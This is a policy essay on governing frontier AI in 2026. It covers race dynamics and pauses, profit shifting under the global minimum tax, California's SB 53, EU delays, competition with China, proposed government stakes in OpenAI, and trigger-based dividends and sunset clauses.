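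These results differ from the 2013 model's because teams in that model choose their safety level once and cannot adjust it. Information is more useful to companies that can slow down in response to each other. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. A regulator that could inspect every developer's internal models would make enforcement easier without having to tell any company how far ahead the others were.

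A common limit would also achieve much more than one company's restraint. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers moving from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best scientists in every field. The transition takes 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common limit on research, and the limit lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a scenario, so the exact figures deserve little weight. If only one developer adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly, and most of the benefit depends on binding all three.

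### When a company gains by moving its profits

Taxes create a similar problem between countries. Suppose a developer makes $10 billion a year in profit, which its home country taxes at 21%. Reporting that profit in a country with a 5% rate would save it $1.6 billion a year. If the costs of moving, such as lawyers, exit taxes and staff who refuse to go, come to $1 billion a year, the company still gains $600 million a year.

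The highest tax rate the home country can charge without losing the profit is the foreign rate plus the cost of moving as a share of profit. With a foreign rate of 5%, a moving cost of $1 billion and a profit of $10 billion, the limit is 5% + ($1 billion ÷ $10 billion) = 15%. If profit rose to $100 billion and moving still cost $1 billion, the limit would fall to 6%. Moving costs would probably rise too, but an AI company's most valuable property is a set of files and the legal rights to them. The company can sometimes transfer those rights to a foreign subsidiary without moving any engineers.

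The global minimum tax, which more than 135 countries backed in 2021, raises the lowest rate a company can find. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* explains that multinationals with more than €750 million in revenue must pay at least 15% in each country where they operate, with a top-up tax making up the difference if a country charges less. In the example, the foreign rate becomes 15%. Moving would then save the company only $600 million and cost it $1 billion, so it stays. Its home country could raise its rate to 25% before leaving would save the company money.

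President Trump withdrew the US from the agreement in January 2025, and a compromise that partly exempts American companies took effect a year later. According to EY (2026), groups with an American parent no longer face the two rules that let other governments collect top-up tax on profits earned elsewhere, but they still pay any top-up tax that a country charges on profits earned within its borders. The justification is that US law already taxes these companies' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026).

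If OpenAI shifted profit to a country with its own 15% top-up tax, it would still pay 15% there. In a country without one, only American tax law would limit how much tax it saved. If OpenAI moved its parent company abroad, it could lose the exemption. Congress therefore has some room, though limited, to raise taxes on AI profits on its own. Taxes on AI use are harder to escape, since governments can charge them where the customers are.

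### Have companies left?

No frontier developer is publicly known to have left California because of SB 53, which has been in force for 11 months. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved its headquarters to Texas, but it announced the move in 2024, before the law existed. xAI still publishes a safety framework to comply with SB 53. A developer that moved its headquarters would probably still be subject to the law while it did business with Californians, so SB 53 gives developers little reason to leave.

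This is good evidence that a cheap disclosure rule does not drive companies out, but almost no evidence about how they would respond to an expensive tax. Several technology billionaires reportedly left California before the cut-off date in the proposed wealth tax that voters later rejected, though a person can move more easily than a company with thousands of employees.

Guernsey, a British island with very low company taxes, has raised its rate for large multinationals under the minimum tax. The head of its treasury told the Financial Times that fewer than 10% of them were relocating as a result (Speck 2026, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*). A larger exodus would not have been surprising, since low tax was probably one reason many of them came. But other low-tax places, such as Jersey and Bermuda, were also raising taxes, so the companies had fewer places to go. Guernsey's experience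 therefore supports a shared minimum more than it supports one country acting alone. An Oxford tax specialist also told the newspaper that the longer-term effects would appear only over the next few years.

### Why Europe postponed some of its rules

The EU retreated in 2026, and people on both sides of the argument cite this. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, 2 August 2028. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, so the delays are 16 months and one year.

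Competition was part of the reason for the delay. In 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, partly to protect Europe's competitiveness. But the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and the European Commission gave this as a main reason for the delay. The EU might therefore have postponed the rules even without foreign competition.

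The EU kept its disclosure duties for developers of general-purpose models, and its power to fine those developers took effect in August as planned. The same amendment added a ban on AI apps that create fake nude images. Competitive pressure therefore seems to have helped delay costly rules on how thousands of businesses use AI, but not the disclosure duties on a few large developers.

### Would rules hand the lead to China?

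*The Selfish Moratorium* quotes a 2025 warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that a moratorium on advanced AI would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The Trump administration makes a similar case against state AI laws. The strongest version of the argument is that the leading country will gain military and economic power it can use for decades, and that losing a few months could decide which country leads. If Chinese developers won, Americans would also depend on models from companies that don't have to explain themselves to Congress.

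China's best open-weight models trail the best American models by some months, a gap small enough to take the competition seriously. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led all open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Disclosure shortens that lead very little. SB 53 lets a developer publish its report on the day it releases a model, without waiting for approval. Employing 100 people at $500,000 each to write the required documents would cost $50 million a year, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter pace. The same team would cost a company with $500 million in revenue a tenth of its sales, which is a good reason to exempt smaller developers. The documents do not have to contain training methods, and Chinese developers can learn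 far more by using or stealing American models. Most frontier AI laws also address the security of model weights, which helps protect the lead.

The argument is stronger against rules that delay AI development or reduce investment in it. If the American lead were six months, a 45-day emergency suspension under the FRONTIER Act could use up about a quarter of it. Taking half of every AI company's stock could do more damage by discouraging investment for years.

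China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering many chatbots to the public, although the assessment is largely about political content. The Chinese developer Moonshot also gave up some performance for safety despite the competition. It removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That was still far above its predecessor's score of 33%.

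A country that wins the race could also lose control of the AI it built. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel et al., 2026) models two countries that choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. Because a catastrophe would hit both countries, a purely self-interested country in the model would choose to pause under some conditions. The model is about a complete halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, so it has little bearing on whether a company should publish a safety framework.

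Fear of a rival can persist even when the facts don't support it. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it thought Germany might get there first. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Congress could reduce this problem by having the federal testing office, CAISI, measure the gap with China every few months and publish the result. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. Testing only released models would reveal little that rivals could not find out themselves, and it would give voters an idea of how long the country could delay without falling behind China.

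## What happens when the terms are set by private deal or in haste?

Fear of falling behind can also lead a government to skip the legislature. In 2026 the White House dealt directly with AI companies over public shares in them and the release of their new models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was reportedly involved in both.

### From a private pitch to a 5% offer

Sam Altman suggested a government stake to President Trump in early 2025, according to Quartz, more than a year before the press reported it.

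| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Altman raises the idea of a stake with Trump |
| April 2026 | OpenAI publishes its proposal for a public wealth fund |
| 21 May | Trump cancels the signing of an executive order on AI |
| 2 June | Trump signs a revised order, and Sanders announces his plan to take 50% of AI companies |
| 5 June | Trump tells reporters that the public could receive "pieces" of AI companies |
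| June | Anthropic disables its two most advanced models because of US export controls |
| About 26 June | OpenAI delays the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request |
| 30 June | The administration lifts its restrictions on Anthropic's models |
| 2 July | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% |
| 28 September | Trump says he might take stakes in AI companies |

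Altman asked to see Sanders the same week the senator announced his plan. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*, report that Altman wanted to work with Sanders to promote public ownership but could not support 50%. They did not agree on a figure. Altman also took the idea to Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.

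Anthropic stayed out of the talks, according to The Star's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports* (2026). An unnamed source told Reuters the same thing on the day the 5% offer became public, but nobody from the company or the government confirmed it on the record, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. Google and Meta had given no sign of joining either.

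The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people for its report, and OpenAI declined to comment. Neither side has published a draft agreement, so the public doesn't know what OpenAI wanted in return, or whether the talks also covered the release of its models. Such secrecy extends beyond AI. Patterson and Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* cites a list of 30 federal investments in private companies, worth $26.7 billion, that the administration had announced since January 2025. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations compiled the list himself because the details were scattered.

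Trump returned to the subject in an interview with TIME on 28 September. He ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies but said of taking shares in them, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By early December neither side had announced a deal.

### A voluntary review that was hard to refuse

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the review as voluntary and lasting 30 days. The government tests the models for cybersecurity risks, according to *Trump says his team will look into US taking stake in AI* (News Times, 2026). Trump said he had cancelled a signing planned for May because he disliked parts of that version and did not want to weaken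 the United States against China. Other outlets reported that the technology industry had objected. The May version was reportedly stronger, but people outside the talks would need to see both texts to tell how much the companies gained.

The government also had compulsory tools. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models worldwide. According to Tom's Hardware, the United States had previously used such controls on AI hardware but never on a model. The Defense Department had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. When Axios (2026) asked Trump in mid-June whether he saw the company as a threat to national security, he answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe."

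BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reports that OpenAI then delayed GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval. Nobody has published the request, so it is unclear whether officials made it under the new order or had found a specific danger. It is a reasonable but unconfirmed inference that OpenAI complied because it feared being treated as Anthropic had been. OpenAI could lawfully have ignored the order, but the government had just made a rival's best models unusable.

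The delay may still have been the right decision, since a few weeks of waiting would matter little if GPT-5.6 could have helped criminals break into banks. But the public could not judge whether the delay was justified. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress at least would see every order to suspend a model.

### Was OpenAI buying lighter rules?

The 5% offer became public six days after OpenAI delayed its model, which made it look like an attempt to buy better treatment. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer seemed to be a "political move" to win the administration's favour. Hillman describes a stake in OpenAI as closer to political insurance than to industrial policy. The Next Web suggests that OpenAI was protecting itself against Sanders's much larger demand.

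The dates support this suspicion less than they seem to. Altman had been making the suggestion for more than a year. Axios' *Trump* reports that people in the industry had already discussed stakes of 1% to 5% by 6 June, almost three weeks before the delay. The delay therefore can't explain the idea or the rough size of the offer, though it may explain why someone told a newspaper about it that week.

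There is also little sign that offering shares helped OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly offered none, and the administration lifted its restrictions anyway. OpenAI had been suggesting a stake since early 2025 and still had to hold back its model. Trump told TIME that he opposes AI regulation because it could put companies out of business, so OpenAI did not need to offer shares to win his opposition to new laws. Easier approval for its own models would have been more valuable, and an informal favour like that might leave no written record.

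It is easier to show that there was a conflict of interest than that the two sides made a bargain. Altman discussed the stake with Lutnick, who reportedly told him to wait for approval. Lutnick's department also controlled exports of AI models. Congress could put separate officials in charge of government stakes and export controls, and require the government to publish any agreement before it takes effect.

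Sebastian Mallaby suspects that OpenAI's main motive was financial. He thinks a government stake would lead investors to expect officials to help OpenAI find customers. After the Intel deal, Lutnick reportedly called other technology executives to ask them to consider Intel when they needed chips. A government that owned shares might also be more likely to rescue OpenAI if the company ran out of money, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, opposed any public ownership because he thought it would bring the government and AI companies too close.

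Supporters of a deal can reply that Congress has given the public nothing, while the administration has at least obtained shares in Intel. Those shares had risen nearly 400% by July, and Trump told TIME that the country had made about $60 billion. Public property has gained value, but nobody has received any money from it. Hillman thinks officials have given very little thought to how they would sell such stakes, and a large sale could push the price down.

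A private deal with OpenAI would probably not avoid Congress. The Intel deal is being challenged in court on the grounds that the government needed explicit permission from Congress to become a part-owner of a listed company. According to Rebecca Patterson, a House bill would give such investments a legal framework.

### How long each process takes

| Process | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | From Trump's cancelled signing to the revised order | 12 days |
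| State law | California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 months |
| Citizens' assembly | French climate convention, from first meeting to the resulting law | 22 months |
| European law | AI Act, from proposal to the first duties on general-purpose models | 52 months |
| Agency rule | US reporting of cyber incidents, from the law to a settled definition of an incident | More than four years |
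| Private deal | OpenAI stake, from Altman's first suggestion | At least 20 months, with no known agreement |

California wrote SB 53, passed it and put it into force while Altman was still discussing his stake. An executive order is much faster, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly. Even a completed deal might not pay people soon. Alaska created its fund in 1976 but paid residents nothing for six years.

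AI companies release models faster than any legislature can pass laws about them. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A law about particular models would be out of date before it took effect. SB 53 avoids this by regulating developers instead.

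The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gives a stronger reason to hurry. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If Congress introduced a bill in January 2027 and moved as fast as California did, the law would take effect in January 2028, so these are also the odds that such AI would arrive before the law.

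The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which is weak support for a national timetable. Before the update, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance that an AI researcher of this kind would arrive before 2029. A forecast that changed so much in one update could change back. Employment would probably also change more slowly than the models, since businesses take time to reorganise.

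A legislature can act on the forecast without believing it. But the forecast justifies hurrying disclosure much more than hurrying public ownership, because a premature disclosure law would do far less damage if the forecast proved wrong.

### The costs of being early and of being late

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that control has become expensive.

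Evidence about AI profits is still poor. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. But the company reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter alone, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The two figures may measure losses differently, but legislators who relied on the projection could have badly misjudged how soon there would be profits to share.

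Laws written in a hurry also give officials a lot of freedom. In September 2008 the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets. Congress passed a much longer law within two weeks, and less than two weeks after that the Treasury announced it would buy shares in banks instead. Buying shares was probably the better policy, but it was not what the Treasury had asked Congress to approve.

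Delaying a compulsory transfer until after a company lists on the stock market changes who bears the loss. Suppose a founder received shares worth $1 each, and a pension fund bought some for $100 each after the listing. If the transfer then halves the price to $50, the founder is still $49 ahead on each share, while the pension fund has lost $50. Before the listing, nearly all of the loss would have fallen on founders, staff and early investors. Anthropic listed in November, so this shift has already begun there. OpenAI has not listed yet.

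Delay also gives the companies more money to spend on the elections that decide their taxes. But deciding early creates interest groups too. Once auditors earn fees from a rule or families rely on a payment, they will defend it even if later evidence shows it was a mistake.

### A dividend that starts automatically

A trigger rule lets legislators choose a policy before they know whether they will need it. The trigger could be a fall in labour's share of national income, the part that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest goes mostly to owners as profits, rent and interest. Suppose national income is $25 trillion and workers receive 60% of it, roughly as in the United States. Congress passes a dividend that starts when the share falls below 57%. A tax on profits and other capital income then collects half of the shortfall, and the government divides the money equally among 340 million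 people.

| Labour's share | Shortfall below 57% | Total dividend | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% or more | None | $0 | $0 |
| 56% | $250 billion | $125 billion | $370 |
| 55% | $500 billion | $250 billion | $740 |
| 50% | $1.75 trillion | $875 billion | $2,570 |

At 55%, the tax would take about 2.2% of all income that does not go to workers. One advantage of the rule over Casar's, which depends on unemployment, is that an ordinary recession would probably not start the payments. Profits usually fall faster than wages in a recession, so labour's share tends to rise.

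The dividend grows gradually because a sudden start would invite manipulation. If the law instead paid everyone $1,000 as soon as the share fell below 57%, the taxpayers who fund it would owe $340 billion at 56.9% and nothing at 57%. Only $25 billion in recorded wages separates the two, so companies would have a strong incentive to record that much more. Under the gradual rule, recording the same $25 billion would save them $12.5 billion.

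Companies could still influence the figure. US statisticians count stock given to employees as part of their pay. If AI companies gave their own staff an extra $250 billion in stock out of profits, labour's share would rise from 55% to 56% and everyone's dividend would fall by half, even though nobody outside those companies had earned any more. Leaving out pay above, say, $1 million a year would fix most of this. A business could also push the figure down by replacing employees with contractors who do the same work for the same pay, because the official figures count much of what contractors earn separately from wages.

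National income is a better basis for a rule than domestic income, a similar measure, unless the parent company itself leaves the country. If an American company records its profit in an Irish subsidiary, that profit still counts towards national income but not towards domestic income, so a rule based on domestic income would reward companies for moving profits abroad.

The government could interfere as well. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates national income, is part of the Commerce Department. In August 2025 Trump fired the head of a different agency, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after it published a weak jobs report. Congress could write the formula into law and have an outside panel check the calculation. The formula should also average the figure over a year, so that one unusual quarter cannot start or stop the payments.

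Averaging delays payments. If labour's share dropped suddenly from 60% to 54%, the four-quarter average would be 58.5% after three months, 57% after six and 55.5% after nine. Statisticians need about two more months to publish the data, so payments could not begin until about 11 months after the drop. A fund would need to keep money ready for people who lost their jobs in the meantime.

Congress can also repeal a trigger once it becomes expensive. A 1997 law automatically cut doctors' fees if spending under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, grew too fast. From 2003 Congress blocked the cuts 17 times, and it abolished the rule in 2015. Doctors felt the cuts directly, while taxpayers hardly noticed the savings. A dividend would have more defenders if the tax and the payments started together, because repealing the tax would then mean cancelling cheques that voters were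 already receiving.

Triggers are less reliable for disclosure. A law could require outside audits only after a test shows that a model has dangerous abilities, but the developer usually runs the test and could choose one that is unlikely to detect them. An independent tester would have to decide when the audit requirement takes effect.

### Expiry dates and mandatory reviews

An expiry date forces legislators to return to a law they wrote on poor evidence. Setting one worked reasonably well in 2008, when Congress gave the Treasury only until the end of 2009 to buy assets, with a possible extension to October 2010. The government had sold its shares in the insurer AIG and the carmaker General Motors by about 2013.

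Whether a law is renewed when it expires depends on who benefits from it. The tax cuts that Congress passed in 2001 were due to end after 2010, but people who had grown used to them fought to keep them, and Congress made most of them permanent in 2013. The federal ban on assault weapons ended in 2004 because its opponents only had to block a vote to renew it. AI companies could end a disclosure law the same way, while payments to households would be more like the tax cuts. So expiry dates suit disclosure duties less well than they suit government stakes and federal limits on state laws, such as the three-year ban in the June draft of the Great American AI Act.

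A mandatory review leaves the law in force while someone checks whether it still works. Under SB 53's review, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year from 2027 on whether to update the law's definitions, including which models it covers. Lawmakers can ignore the advice, and under pressure from companies they might. Congress made such advice harder to ignore when it closed military bases. Once the president had approved a commission's list of closures, it took effect unless Congress voted to reject the whole list. A similar rule could let a technical body lower an AI law's computing threshold unless legislators objected within 45 days. The rule would suit numbers that go out of date, but not deciding how much of a company the public should own.

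### Promises made before anyone knows who will win

The windfall clause depends on developers not knowing who will earn the windfall, because a company is more willing to share money it may never receive. Suppose four developers each have a one-in-four chance of earning $1 trillion, and all four are asked to promise 20% of it to the public. The expected cost to each is $50 billion. If they were asked after one of them had won, the promise would cost the winner $200 billion and the others nothing, so the winner would have a strong reason to refuse.

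Uncertainty about who will earn very large profits from AI is already shrinking, because only a few companies still compete for the lead and Anthropic's shareholders now have a market price to protect. Developers' promises also need enforcement, as OpenAI's abandoned limit on investors' returns suggests. Legislators can use that uncertainty more effectively by passing a tax on very large AI profits while nobody is sure who will owe it. The tax would also cover companies that do not exist yet, which promises from today's developers cannot do.
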